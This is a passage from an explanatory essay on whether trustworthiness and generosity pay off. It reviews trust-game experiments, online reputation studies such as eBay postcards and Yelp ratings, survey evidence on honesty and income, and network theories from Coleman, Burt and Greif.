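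Other experiments support the earlier result. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, cooperation increased when groups could select their members. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* describes a two-round game run by Karolina Sylwester and Gilbert Roberts, in which the more generous players in the first round got more generous partners in the second and earned more overall. It seems fairly safe to say that people prefer generous partners. Whether the chance of being chosen makes people more generous probably depends on how valuable and certain the reward is.

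People weigh generosity against other qualities when they choose partners. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016), participants chose between partners who differed in wealth and in how fairly they shared it. They usually chose the richer of two equally fair partners, but they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one, especially when partners' wealth was likely to change. This makes sense, because a stingy partner will probably stay stingy even if her wealth changes. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022) add that people often claim to value niceness in friends and romantic partners more than they do, so surveys may overstate how much a kind person gains.

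### Status and support

Generosity can also bring respect and influence. The sociologist Robb Willer (2009) ran four studies in which people could contribute to a group at their own expense. In the first, the people who contributed most gained higher status and more influence, and other members cooperated with them more and gave them more valuable gifts. The next two studies found the same and ruled out some alternative explanations. In all three, contributions earned respect because they showed that the contributor wanted to help the group.

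Willer's *A Status Theory of Collective Action* argues that a contribution shows motivation to help the group only if it benefits the group and requires some sacrifice. People judge the sacrifice relative to the contributor's means, so a student who gives £10 may gain more respect than a banker who gives £50. In earlier experiments by the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway, women in mostly male groups gained status through good work only if they also seemed motivated to help the group, which suggests that ability alone is not enough. This is close to the formula for trust capital, in which a low estimate of willingness cancels out a high estimate of ability.

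Willer treats status as relative, so one member can rise only if another falls. If everyone contributes more, average status stays the same. A person who wants to benefit from being generous therefore does best in a group where few others are, although such a group has less to offer her.

Eric Alden Smith, who helped develop the signalling model, later looked for such returns in everyday life. In a 2014 study of an Andean community in Peru, he and Henry Lyle found that people who contributed more to communal work had better reputations, and that people with better reputations had larger support networks. *Sexual Selection of Human Cooperative Behaviour* cites evidence that among the Ache of Paraguay, hunters who shared more food received more when times were hard.

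These patterns do not prove that generosity caused the support. A man with many friends can more easily spend a day on communal work, because one of them can look after his animals. A healthy or prosperous household may have both more labour to give and more friends. To isolate the effect of generosity, a researcher would have to change how much some people contribute while keeping everything else the same, which is easy in a laboratory but nearly impossible in a village.

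A reputation for generosity can also be a poor measure of generosity. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* compared how people in several communities rated their neighbours with how they treated those neighbours in games. The researchers suspect that the poorest people seemed selfish because they could not afford to seem generous. In two communities, neighbours often disagreed, with many rating a person generous and many others rating the same person selfish. In another community, people widely known as generous were more likely to be punished.

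The benefits of generosity may also depend on the kind of relationship. *Cooperation is not rewarded by friendship* is a study of students' social networks whose full title includes the claim that generous and selfish students "repel each other". People may look for generosity in a business partner but care more about other things in a friend.

### The advantage of a conscience

The economist Robert Frank gave a reason why a sincere person might do better than a calculating one. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he considered someone who blushes when he lies. The blush is embarrassing at the time, but people will prefer to deal with a known blusher when a deal depends on trust. Frank argued that even a purely selfish person might want a conscience if he could choose one. It would commit him to keeping promises he would later be tempted to break, so other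 people would accept his promises. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Frank extended the argument to guilt, anger and sympathy.

A calculating person cannot get the same benefit by being honest only when it serves his interests, because other people know he will cheat when it doesn't. They can safely partner with someone who would feel terrible about cheating, even when he would gain from it, provided they can tell what he is like.

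The trust game shows how accurately customers must judge character. Suppose a customer deals with a trustee once and nobody else ever learns what happened. As before, the trustee earns 10 by honouring trust and 25 by abusing it. A trustee with a conscience always honours it, and an opportunist always abuses it. Customers judge a trustee's character correctly with probability *a*, and trust only those who seem honest. On average, a trustee with a conscience earns 10*a* and an opportunist earns 25(1 − *a*).

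| Accuracy of customers' judgement | Average earnings with a conscience | Average earnings of an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 12.5 |
| 71% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 8 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.5 |

A conscience benefits its owner if customers are right more than about 71 per cent of the time. If the temptation were 100 instead of 25, they would have to be right more than 91 per cent of the time.

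The result also depends on how many people have a conscience. Suppose that customers judge a trustee's honesty correctly 80 per cent of the time, and that a customer gains 10 from honest treatment and loses 10 if the trustee cheats. If fewer than 20 per cent of trustees are honest, most of those who seem honest are opportunists, so customers trust nobody. If more than 80 per cent are honest, even someone who seems dishonest is probably honest, so customers trust everybody and opportunists earn 25 each time. If the more profitable type becomes more common over time, the honest share will rise from any point above 20 per cent to about 80 per cent, and then stop. Frank also expected some cheats to survive, because people would fail to detect them.

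A 1989 review in The New York Review of Books criticised Frank for moving back and forth between denying that people act for material benefit and explaining their unselfishness by the material benefits it brings. The reviewer also described three television technicians whom a gunman shot dead in Manhattan in 1982 when they tried to rescue a woman from him. A society of people like them would be safer for everyone, but their courage did not benefit them. Frank's argument is about the average benefit of a disposition, so it holds only if the ordinary rewards of being trusted outweigh rare disasters like this one.

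Strangers also probably cannot detect a conscience accurately enough. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* tested whether emotional expressions reveal who will cooperate, and found that strangers could not identify defectors. If customers' guesses are no better than chance, opportunists earn two and a half times as much as honest people. Any visible sign of honesty also gives cheats a reason to learn to fake it. Frank's argument is more convincing for old friends and colleagues, who have seen how a person behaves under pressure, than for strangers. A company or an AI agent has no face to read, so people must look for other evidence of its motives.

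### Helping without asking the price

One sign of sincere generosity is agreeing to help before asking how much effort it will take. If a friend needs a lift and a man says yes before asking where she is going, he may end up driving 200 miles. Someone who helps only when it is easy would rather ask first than take that risk, which is why the quick yes is informative.

Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Martin Nowak and David Rand found in 2016 that people who helped without calculating the cost won more trust than people who calculated it and then helped. In their first experiment, people could look up the exact cost before deciding whether to help. In the second, the researchers measured how long people spent considering the cost. Observers then decided how far to trust them in a trust game. The people who had helped without calculating also proved more trustworthy.

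But people were also more likely to help without calculating when observers could see how they decided, so some of them were apparently doing it to look good. Helping without calculating therefore didn't prove that someone was sincere, but it was still a useful signal, because the people who did it were more trustworthy on average.

Observers have good reason to be suspicious of public generosity. In an experiment by Tamas Bereczkei and colleagues, described in *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money*, 25 per cent of students volunteered for charities when their classmates could not see them and 50 per cent when they could. If everyone who would volunteer in private would also do so in public, half of the public volunteers offered to help only because their classmates were watching.

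According to the same article, an audience makes the most difference to people who are especially selfish or manipulative. *Kill them with kindness* (Fisher, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 103 women and found that those who competed with others through kindness scored much higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people. The sample was small and the women described their own behaviour, so this is only weak evidence that the keenest competitors make bad partners.

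Raihani and Power (2021), in *No good deed goes unpunished*, reviewed evidence that generous people can lose their good reputation, and that others sometimes ostracise or even punish them. This is more likely when observers think the help was strategic, and people often hide or play down their good deeds as a result. Their other explanation is that observers may resent generosity that harms them, even when it is sincere. In a market for partners, Eva's gift of 8 makes Gita's gift of 5 look stingy, so Gita has a reason to disparage Eva.

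### Does calculated benevolence defeat itself?

If people reward generosity because it shows concern for others, and generosity aimed at a reward shows no such concern, then people who are generous to get the reward should not receive it. This would be a problem for the argument that benevolence is a form of capital, because anyone who acted on it would lose the benefits.

The evidence does not show that generosity must be sincere to attract partners. The strategic helpers in Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment did better than the others. In Batistoni and colleagues' study, the onlookers who could be chosen knew that a chooser would see their decision, and choosers still nearly always preferred the more generous one. A chooser only needs to think that one candidate would make a better partner than the other, even if she doubts that he is selfless.

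A calculated gift can be informative too. A shopkeeper who gives generous refunds to attract customers shows that he values their future business, which is what a partner wants to know in the model based on patience. Many partners, such as the shopkeeper's regular customers, may therefore care more about conduct than about motive.

A trustee's motives matter more when the future may differ from the past. In the repeated trust game, a selfish trustee with a discount factor of 0.9 stays honest as long as one abuse brings him no more than 100. A customer can safely ignore his motives if he could never gain more than 50 by cheating her. But his motives matter to an elderly widow who is about to give him control of savings worth more than 100, because his good record comes from situations in which honesty was in his interest. They also matter when nobody will see what he does, or when he is about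 to retire. In these situations real benevolence has an advantage over calculation, because the trustee's incentives no longer protect the trustor.

People who start out giving for calculated reasons may come to give more sincerely. In Willer's fourth study, people who learned that the group respected them for their contributions went on to contribute more, identified more closely with the group, and reported a stronger wish to help it. Being respected seems to have made them care more, although the study could not show how long this lasted.

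Benevolent people can also expect a return without acting for the sake of it. A nurse who knows that her patients will thank her can still be sincere. The paradox applies to people who would stop helping if the return disappeared. Observers can identify these people only when the return does disappear, or when these people think nobody is watching.

Sincerity requires sacrifice for the same reason. A sincere person helps even when nobody will hear of it, while a calculating person does not. Suppose she helps ten times a year, giving up 4 units of benefit each time, and other people hear about only five of these occasions. She then gives up 20 units a year on help that nobody hears about. She does better than the calculating person only if people can recognise and value her sincerity enough to offer her partnerships worth more than 20 units a year above his.

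## How large are the returns that have been measured?

A person who acts honestly in an anonymous, one-off game gives up money without gaining a reputation. Such games therefore provide a baseline for the returns people earn when others know their record. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe ran the classic one in 1995 with students at the University of Minnesota. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, both players started with $10, and the experimenters tripled whatever the first player sent. Nobody, including the experimenters, could find out who had made which decision.

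Thirty of the 32 senders sent money. Of the 28 recipients whose partners had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the sender had risked. Berg and her colleagues then ran the game again with 28 new pairs, who first read a summary of what the earlier players had done.

| | First run | After reading the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average sent | $5.16 | $5.36 |
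| Average returned | $4.66 | $6.46 |
| Average returned when the sender risked $5 | $7.17 | $7.14 |
| Average returned when the sender risked $10 | $10.20 | $13.17 |

In the first run, the average recipient received $15.48 and gave back 30 per cent of it, so honesty cost her $4.66. Recipients were more generous in the second run, perhaps because the summary led them to think that returning money was normal, but the evidence for a real difference is weak.

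Senders in the first run of the trust game lost 50 cents on average. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that many later experiments also found losses, and that people who regarded trust purely as an investment would keep making bad investments. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined the results of 162 replications, which had more than 23,000 participants in total. Senders typically pass on about half their money, the experimenter multiplies it, and recipients return a little over a third of the multiplied sum. The sender therefore makes a small profit if the experimenter triples the money and a loss if he only doubles it.

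The results also depend on how the game is run and who plays it. According to *Trust games*, people sent less when they might not be paid for their decisions or when their partner was simulated. Recipients returned less if they were students or if they played both roles. Hiding decisions from the experimenter made no significant difference, so people probably do not return money to impress the experimenter.

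### Who gets the most back?

Some senders do much better than others if recipients know whom they are dealing with. Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates and later had 196 of them play a trust game in which the experimenters doubled the money sent. Partners met and counted the friends they had in common before going to separate rooms. Senders passed on an average of $12.41 out of $15, and 71 per cent sent the full $15. Recipients returned an average of $12.30.

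Half the recipients could promise to return at least as much as they were sent, and all but one made the promise. It was not binding and did not raise the average share returned, but it made the amounts they returned more alike. With a promise, 68 per cent returned exactly what they had been sent, compared with 48 per cent without one, so there were fewer cheats but also fewer generous recipients.

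Acquaintance mattered more. In the earlier version of the study, Glaeser and colleagues report that recipients returned 82 per cent of what the sender had sent if the two had never met, and 124 per cent if they had known each other for at least a year. A sender who risked $10 would thus get back $8.20 from a stranger and $12.40 from an old acquaintance.

Race and nationality also affected the outcome. Eleven of the twelve recipients who returned nothing had a partner of a different race, although only about 59 per cent of the pairs were mixed. Senders did not seem to foresee this, since they sent almost as much to partners from other groups as to their own. So some of the variation in how well people are treated has nothing to do with their past conduct.

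The researchers then examined which senders earned the most money. The table shows how much more or less each player earned for a given difference in one of the *sender's* characteristics, with the others held constant.

| Difference in the sender | Sender's earnings | Recipient's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| One more close friend | +$0.17 | −$0.26 |
| One more hour of volunteering a week | +$0.69 | −$0.66 |
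| One more beer a week | +$0.34 | −$0.29 |
| One more hour of paid work a week | −$0.23 | +$0.08 |
| Has a sexual partner | +$4.76 | −$1.90 |

Senders whose fathers had a degree ended with $14.75 on average, and those whose fathers did not ended with $9.29. The second group would have ended with much more if they had kept their $15. But only about one student in ten had a father without a degree, so the second average is based on very few people.

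Glaeser and colleagues call this "individual social capital" and treat it as part of human capital, like skill or education. They call it individual because the senders gained at their partners' expense. Popular senders did not send more, so they did not increase the pair's combined earnings, but they received a larger share of them. However, the recipients' losses are statistically clear only for friends and volunteering, and most senders sent the maximum, so popularity had little room to increase the total.

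These are returns to being liked or looked up to, and it is doubtful how much they reflect trustworthiness. Volunteering comes closest to benevolence. A student who volunteered for three hours a week earned about $2 more than one who did not volunteer, which is a fairly large effect. But the researchers used volunteering to measure how socially connected a student was. The partners had also known each other for less than three months on average, so many recipients probably did not know whether the sender volunteered.

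### What a good record is worth online

Buyers in online marketplaces can see how a seller has treated earlier customers, even if they know nothing else about him. Researchers can see the same record, along with the prices and sales that followed.

In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues ran a field experiment with an established dealer in vintage postcards. He sold matched lots, some under his usual name and some under new names with almost no record. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more, or about 81p on a £10 lot, when he used his established name. The cards and the service were the same, so the difference came from the record.

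This is close to a direct measure of the return on trust capital. Part of that return compensates the dealer for the years he spent earning his reputation, as Shapiro's model implies.

In a second experiment, the same researchers gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings. This did not change how much buyers were willing to pay, perhaps because they were already wary of newcomers. Someone with a bad record can also register under a new name, so a bad record can hardly be worth much less than no record.

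Established sellers have more to lose. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu tracked eBay sellers and found that a seller's sales grew by about 5 per cent a week before his first negative rating and shrank by about 8 per cent a week afterwards. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 122 after four weeks without the bad rating, but 72 with it.

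Buyers may not be responsible for the whole fall. Later negative ratings arrived about 25 per cent faster than the first, which suggests that some sellers took less care once their record was no longer perfect. Others may have been planning to leave the market, since sellers who left received more negative ratings than usual just before they went, as the theory of the last round predicts.

The review site Yelp used to round a restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.24 showed three stars and one averaging 3.26 showed three and a half. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, the economist Michael Luca compared restaurants on either side of these thresholds and estimated that an extra star raises revenue by 5 to 9 per cent. He found the effect only for independent restaurants, not for chains, whose customers already know what to expect.

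Larger but less controlled studies have found effects in the same direction. *Reputation Formation and the Evolution of Cooperation in Anonymous Online Markets* (Andreas Diekmann, Ben Jann and colleagues, 2014) analysed 14,627 auctions of mobile phones and 339,517 of DVDs, and found that sellers with better reputations sold more and got higher prices. *Reputation Effects in Peer-to-Peer Online Markets* (Ruohuang Jiao, Wojtek Przepiorka and Vincent Buskens, 2021) combined 107 studies and also found that a better reputation goes with better sales. The size of the effect varied between studies more than chance could explain, so no single percentage applies to every market.

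### Ratings that mislead

Most of these studies compare sellers who differ in more than their ratings. A seller who packs carefully probably also takes better photographs and answers questions promptly. If buyers pay more because of the photographs, a researcher who has not recorded them will overestimate the rating's effect. The postcard experiment avoids this problem, which is a good reason to weight its estimate of 8.1 per cent more heavily than its modest size would suggest.

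The ratings also overstate how satisfied buyers were. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied eBay auctions of rare coins, where about 99 per cent of the feedback was positive. From the pattern of missing feedback, they inferred that about a fifth of buyers had been at least mildly dissatisfied. Unhappy buyers often kept quiet, in some cases because the seller could retaliate with a bad rating. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

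Suppose that one seller disappoints 5 buyers in 100 and another disappoints 20. If 60 per cent of satisfied buyers leave positive feedback but only 5 per cent of disappointed buyers leave negative feedback, the first seller's rating will be 99.6 per cent positive and the second's 98 per cent. A 15-point difference in service thus appears as a 1.6-point difference in ratings. If the second seller's prices are 8 per cent lower, a researcher using the ratings will conclude that each point is worth about 5 per cent of the price, although each point of actual service is worth only about half a per cent.

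Rating inflation has a similar effect. When nearly every seller has close to five stars, the few remaining differences may be due to luck, so buyers have good reason to ignore them. A study may then find a small return to ratings, even though a record that distinguished good sellers from bad ones would be worth a lot in that market.

Fake reviews weaken the connection between ratings and conduct. Luca and Georgios Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, examined Boston restaurants on Yelp, whose software had filtered out about 16 per cent of the reviews as suspicious. Restaurants with weak reputations were more likely to have suspicious favourable reviews. A restaurant that gains an extra star through fake reviews may attract as many extra customers as one that earned it, at least until those customers have eaten there. The revenue estimates therefore measure the value of a high rating,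 which reflects the value of good conduct only to the extent that the site filters out fake reviews.

### Do honest people earn more?

In *Do Trust and Trustworthiness Pay Off?*, Slemrod and Katuscak (2002) tested whether trusting and trustworthy people are better off in ordinary life. They used household surveys from 18 mostly developed countries in the early 1990s to compare the incomes of people in the same country, after allowing for education, age and sex.

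They measured trust with the standard survey question, which asks whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful. They measured trustworthiness by asking how far respondents thought lying in one's own interest could be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and reversed the scale so that a higher score meant more honesty.

People who said that most others can be trusted had household incomes 7.3 per cent higher than people who did not, but more trustworthy people tended to have lower incomes. Income was about 1.2 per cent lower for each extra point of honesty, an estimated difference of 10.5 per cent between the least and the most honest answers. Few people differ that much in honesty, and for a typical difference (one standard deviation), income was 2.8 per cent lower.

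The income penalty for honesty was smaller in countries where people trusted one another more. Slemrod and Katuscak estimate that honesty goes with higher income where more than 48 per cent of people say that most others can be trusted, a level that only Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States passed. In Brazil, where 7 per cent of people were trusting, a typical increase in honesty went with an income 8.6 per cent lower. The same equation implies an income about 2 per cent higher in Finland, where 63 per cent were trusting.

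The estimates for individual countries are much less consistent. South Africa has the largest penalty, at 4.4 per cent a point. The average across all 18 countries is about 0.4 per cent a point, or 0.2 per cent without South Africa. Spain and India also have clear penalties. No country has a clear reward, and the estimate is negative in Canada, one of the four countries above the threshold. When Slemrod and Katuscak allowed the effects of education, age and sex on income to differ by country, the overall penalty halved. The claim that honest people were not generally richer seems safer than the claim that dishonesty made people rich.

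The pattern across countries is also the opposite of what their theory seems at first to predict. In their model, one person chooses whether to start a deal and another chooses whether to honour it. Partners may deal again after an honest deal, but a cheat has to look for a new partner. Nobody learns how a new partner has treated other people.

Suppose that honouring a deal brings 0.4 and stealing brings 1. A successful partnership has an 80 per cent chance of surviving to the next period, and someone without a partner has a 50 per cent chance of finding one. The average earnings per period are then:

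| Share of new partners who are trusting | Honest person | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In the model, cheating becomes more attractive as trust rises, because a cheat can quickly find another victim. The surveys suggest that honesty does better where trust is high. The model could still be right, because countries may also differ in how long partnerships last and how much honest deals are worth, and Slemrod and Katuscak warn against applying its predictions directly to the data. Another possible explanation is that people in high-trust countries hear about one another's conduct, which the model assumes does not happen.

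A more basic problem is that the survey questions may not measure trust and trustworthiness. In the Harvard experiment, the standard trust question predicted how much people returned but not how much they sent. Glaeser and colleagues concluded that the best way to find out whether someone is trustworthy is to ask whether he trusts others. If they are right, part of the 7.3 per cent gain that Slemrod and Katuscak attribute to trusting may be a return to being trustworthy, and the finding against honesty looks much weaker.

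Questions about a person's own honesty were worse predictors of behaviour. Students who described themselves as trustworthy returned no more than the others, and an index of how seldom they lied was only weakly related to how much they returned. Slemrod and Katuscak acknowledge that someone who says lying is never justified may be very honest or may be lying. They also cite an experiment in Tanzania by Anders Danielson and Håkan Holm that had different results. The trust question there predicted neither trusting nor trustworthy behaviour. People's descriptions of their own trustworthiness did predict how much they returned, but not after the researchers controlled for their general willingness to give.

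Income may also affect the answers. A rich person can afford to lose a little money to a cheat, or to punish him, and so may be more willing to trust. To separate cause from effect, Slemrod and Katuscak looked for something that affects trust but is not affected by income, and found nothing suitable. For trustworthiness they used religious belief and upbringing, and got results similar to their main ones. That method works only if religion affects income through honesty alone, which is hard to believe.

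### Trusting too much

A yes-or-no question about trust also cannot show whether people can trust too much. *The Right Amount of Trust* (Jeffrey Butler, Paola Giuliano and Luigi Guiso, 2016) used European survey data in which people rated their trust in others from 0 to 10. Income rose with trust up to a point and then fell. People at either extreme lost about as much income as people lose by not going to university.

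Coleman's rule shows how both mistakes cost money. Suppose 60 per cent of people are honest, and someone is offered two deals. In the first, he gains 10 if his partner is honest and loses 10 if not. In the second, he could gain the same amount but lose 30.

- A person who knows that 60 per cent are honest accepts the first deal, which is worth 2 on average, and refuses the second.
- A person who thinks that only 40 per cent are honest refuses both and earns nothing.
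- A person who thinks that 90 per cent are honest accepts both. The second costs her 6 on average, so she ends up losing 4.

Honest people may be especially prone to trusting others too much. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people, when asked how trustworthy others are, judge partly by their own trustworthiness, since psychologists have found that people overestimate how similar others are to themselves. An honest person who does this will be cheated more often than a suspicious one. Her honesty would then be associated with a lower income even if nobody penalised her for it, and she could remedy this by judging others better, without becoming less honest.

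### A record and a disposition

The postcard experiment and the income surveys measure different things, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be right. Resnick and his colleagues varied the dealer's track record while keeping the dealer the same. Slemrod and Katuscak compared people with different attitudes to honesty, and had no data on what others knew about those people's conduct.

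Suppose a dealer with a good record sells 100 lots a year at £10 each, and the record adds 81p to each sale, or £81 a year. In 20 of those sales, he could substitute a card worth £5 less without the buyer ever noticing. If he is honest, he earns the extra £81 but gives up the £100 he could have made by cheating. A dealer who cheats only when he is sure of not being caught has the same record and earns both amounts. Both dealers profit from a good record, but the honest one ends the year £100 poorer.

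In practice the second dealer will sometimes misjudge what a buyer can notice, and then he may lose much more than £5. If customers discovered even one of his 20 substitutions a year, and his weekly sales then fell as they did for the sellers in Cabral and Hortaçsu's study, honesty could easily be the better policy. An honest dealer also doesn't have to work out which buyers are careless.

In many jobs, employers have few such chances to see that a worker is honest. An employer who assumes that every warehouse worker steals a little may pay an honest one no more than the rest.

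## Which networks and institutions make trustworthiness pay?

A warehouse owner who can't tell which applicants would steal may still hire an honest one if his sister once supervised that applicant. Whether honesty is rewarded often depends on connections like this and on how courts, trade associations and other institutions respond to cheating.

In *Economic Action and Social Structure*, the sociologist Granovetter (1985) asked why fraud does not ruin everyday business. Some economists credited contracts, deferred pay and similar arrangements that penalise cheating. Granovetter considered these a substitute for trust, and thought that people restrained by nothing else would keep finding clever ways around them. Other economists credited a general morality. He agreed that it exists, since drivers trust petrol attendants with a $20 bill when buying $5 worth of petrol. But he thought it was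 the main safeguard only in cases like tipping at a distant roadside restaurant, where the customer and waiter are strangers, will probably never meet again, and have no acquaintances who might hear about the tip.

Granovetter argued that most dealings are *embedded* in continuing personal relations. He later described social embeddedness as the extent to which economic action depends on actions or institutions that are not economic in content, goals or processes (Granovetter, 2005). For example, a builder who buys timber from his cousin's husband has to consider family relations as well as the contract.

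Embeddedness also affects what people know. A general reputation for reliability is useful, but Granovetter thinks people prefer the word of a trusted informant who has dealt with the person, and prefer their own experience to either. Their own experience is easy to get, detailed and accurate. A continuing partner also has future business to protect, and may have become something of a friend. A trustee's good record therefore counts most with people who already deal with him, and counts less with each step away from them.

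### How closure exposes a cheat

How far news of someone's conduct travels depends on who knows whom. In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, Coleman compared two small networks. In the open one, A deals with B and C, who do not know each other. If A cheats B, only B can respond, and B may be too weak to do much. In the closed one, B and C know each other, so they can punish A together, or C can reward B for punishing A. Coleman called this property closure.

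Suppose that A has cheated B and now wants to do business with D. Each acquaintance that B and D share has a 20 per cent chance of telling D. The chance that D hears the news is zero if B and D share no acquaintances, 20 per cent if they share one, 36 per cent if they share two and 49 per cent if they share three. In the earlier repeated trust game, a trustee with a discount factor of 0.8 was better off being honest if the chance of exposure was at least 37.5 per cent. It therefore takes at least three shared acquaintances to keep A honest.

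Closure can also raise the penalty for cheating. People who are neighbours, relatives and business partners at once can use one relationship to enforce obligations in another. A man who cheats his brother-in-law may lose a customer and also fall out with his family.

Coleman concluded that "closure creates trustworthiness in a social structure". More accurately, closure increases the rewards of trustworthy conduct, since a dishonest member may behave well only because everyone is watching. Closed networks can also spread unfair stories. Ronald Burt, another sociologist, found that closure is associated with distrust and character assassination as strongly as with trust. An honest person with one influential enemy may therefore be better off in a town where people talk less.

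### What open networks offer

In *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital*, Burt argues that people gain more from contacts who do not know one another. He calls a gap between two groups a structural hole, and a person who connects them can act as a broker. In his example, James and Robert each have six strong ties and one weak one. All of James's contacts belong to his own group. Robert also has a contact in each of two other groups, so he hears of opportunities earlier and can bring together people who would not otherwise meet.

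Burt measures how closed a person's network is with an index of constraint:

*C* = 100 × Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ + Σ_q *p*ᵢ_q *p*_qⱼ)²

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of person *i*'s relations invested in contact *j*, and the inner sum adds what *i* invests in *j* indirectly through other contacts *q*. Someone with three equally close contacts who do not know one another scores 3 × (1/3)² × 100, or about 33. If those contacts are also equally close to one another, each term becomes (1/3 + 2/9)² and the score rises to about 93. Robert scores 15 and James scores 31.

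In five groups of managers, those with more constrained networks tended to have worse evaluations, later promotions or lower pay. Among quality teams at a manufacturing company, the correlation between average constraint and the team's rating was −0.79. Most of these studies measured networks and success at the same time, so success may have attracted the contacts. For investment officers, however, the network data predated the bonuses by five months.

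These benefits come from a person's position in a network, and Robert may be no more honest than James. The gaps between groups that make Robert useful also let him tell each group a different story. But an honest person can benefit from knowing a broker. James's good name may do little for him outside his own group until somebody like Robert vouches for him. Burt thinks the two kinds of network work best together, with closure inside a team to help its members cooperate and varied contacts outside it.

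### The Maghribi traders

The economic historian Avner Greif described probably the best-known closed trading network, the Maghribi traders, in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989). They were Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, and many of their letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. A merchant in Cairo who shipped goods to Sicily needed an agent there to sell them, but could not see what price the agent really got. Greif argued that courts were of little help. In his account, the traders hired one another as agents, spread news by letter, and collectively refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

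Greif gives the example of Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem whom traders accused of embezzlement in about 1055. Greif writes that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with Abun until he compensated the victim.

Greif argues that a merchant in Sicily would turn away a useful agent who had cheated someone else because a known cheat is more expensive to keep honest. Suppose that ten merchants each need an agent in one season out of ten, that the agent can steal 15 dinars, and that his discount factor is 0.9 a season. If he earns *w* dinars a season more than in his next best job, the extra income from his future work is worth 9*w* today for all ten merchants together and 0.9*w* for any one of them.

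- If only the victim stops hiring a cheat, the agent stays honest when 0.9*w* is at least 15, so the premium must be about 17 dinars.
- If all ten stop hiring him, 9*w* must be at least 15, and a premium of about 1.7 dinars is enough.
- An agent whom the other nine already shun has only one merchant's business to lose. That merchant would have to pay him the higher premium, and does better to hire someone with a clean record.

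Each merchant therefore has a selfish reason to join the boycott, provided he expects the others to join. Under image scoring, by contrast, a donor who refuses to help a cheat damages her own reputation.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) challenged this history in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They found that the traders used courts and other legal procedures and did business with outsiders. In their view, none of Greif's examples shows a coalition collectively punishing a cheat. The letters show that the merchants worried about their reputations, as merchants did elsewhere, and sometimes stopped dealing with people they distrusted.

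In *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?*, published the same year, Greif replied that many of the court cases his critics cited had nothing to do with agents in long-distance trade, and that the commercial documents rarely show merchants taking their agents to court. The letters record few boycotts, which could mean either that the threat of one usually deterred cheating or that there was no such threat. Reputation probably mattered to these merchants, but the evidence for a strict collective boycott is thin, and a merchant could have threatened both to spread news of cheating and to sue.

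### The diamond trade

New York's diamond dealers combine closure with formal institutions. Coleman describes a dealer who hands a bag of stones, perhaps worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, to another dealer to examine in private, with no formal insurance against getting back inferior stones. When Coleman wrote in the 1980s, most of these dealers belonged to a close Jewish community in Brooklyn, where they married into one another's families and attended the same synagogues. A dealer who swapped a stone risked losing his family, religious and community ties. Without these ties, dealers would have needed expensive insurance or could not have traded this way at all.

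The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein studied the diamond trade's formal rules in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators, who knew the business and worked more quickly and privately than a court. The club kept a case secret unless the loser failed to pay, in which case it made his default public and the news reached diamond exchanges in other countries. He could also lose his membership, and with it his access to the trading floor.

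This secrecy gives a dealer a strong reason to pay, because paying protects his reputation. But other dealers may never learn about a dispute that he settled. They can be fairly confident that he will pay them, but they know less about his character than they would with a fully public record.

Under this system, a dealer's good name let him borrow stones and close deals on his word. An equally honest outsider could not easily get the same benefit, because he would have had no relatives in the trade to vouch for him and less to lose in the community if he cheated.

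### Do connections reveal who is trustworthy?

Networks could help people find honest partners or make them behave better towards partners they know. Alberti, Conte and colleagues (2024), in *On the relational aspects of trust and trustworthiness*, tried to separate these effects. They put 420 people, mostly students in Jena, into groups of six. Each person divided about 15 tokens among the other five, the experimenters tripled the gifts, and the recipients decided how much to return. Senders could not keep any tokens, so their choices showed whom they trusted rather than how generous they were. Recipients did not know who had sent them what.

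The groups then played at least 30 rounds of a game in which two players formed a link if both proposed it. Each player earned 100 points for everyone she could reach, directly or through others, but lost 90 for each direct link. Afterwards they divided tokens again, and senders could now favour people whose behaviour they had seen.

| | Before the links | After the links |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who divided the tokens as evenly as possible | 81% | 47% |
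| Average share that recipients returned | 20.25% | 17.09% |
| Senders' average earnings, in tokens | 8.42 | 6.42 |

Senders gave more to people they had often been directly linked to, and less to people who had often been isolated. But these choices did not help them find more trustworthy recipients. When Alberti and colleagues applied the second set of divisions to what recipients had been willing to return at the start, they found that senders would have earned 8.30 tokens, about the same as before. A recipient's number of links did not predict how much she returned either.

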